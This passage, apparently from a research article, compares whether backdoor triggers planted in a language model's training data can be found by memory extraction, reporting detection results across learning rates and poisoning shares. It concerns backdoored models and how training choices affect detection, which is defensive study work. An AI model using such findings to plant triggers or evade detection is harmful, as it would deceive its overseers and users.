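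Yan and colleagues didn't test memory extraction or Khilar's method. Aggressive training would probably make extraction easier, since the model is trained on the poisoned examples more often, while conservative training could leave too little memorised text to find. Khilar's method identified the trigger in all four models trained at altered learning rates, two at a quarter of the usual rate and two at twice the usual rate. But 12.5% of those models' training examples contained the trigger, 25 times the share in Yan and colleagues' conservative training.
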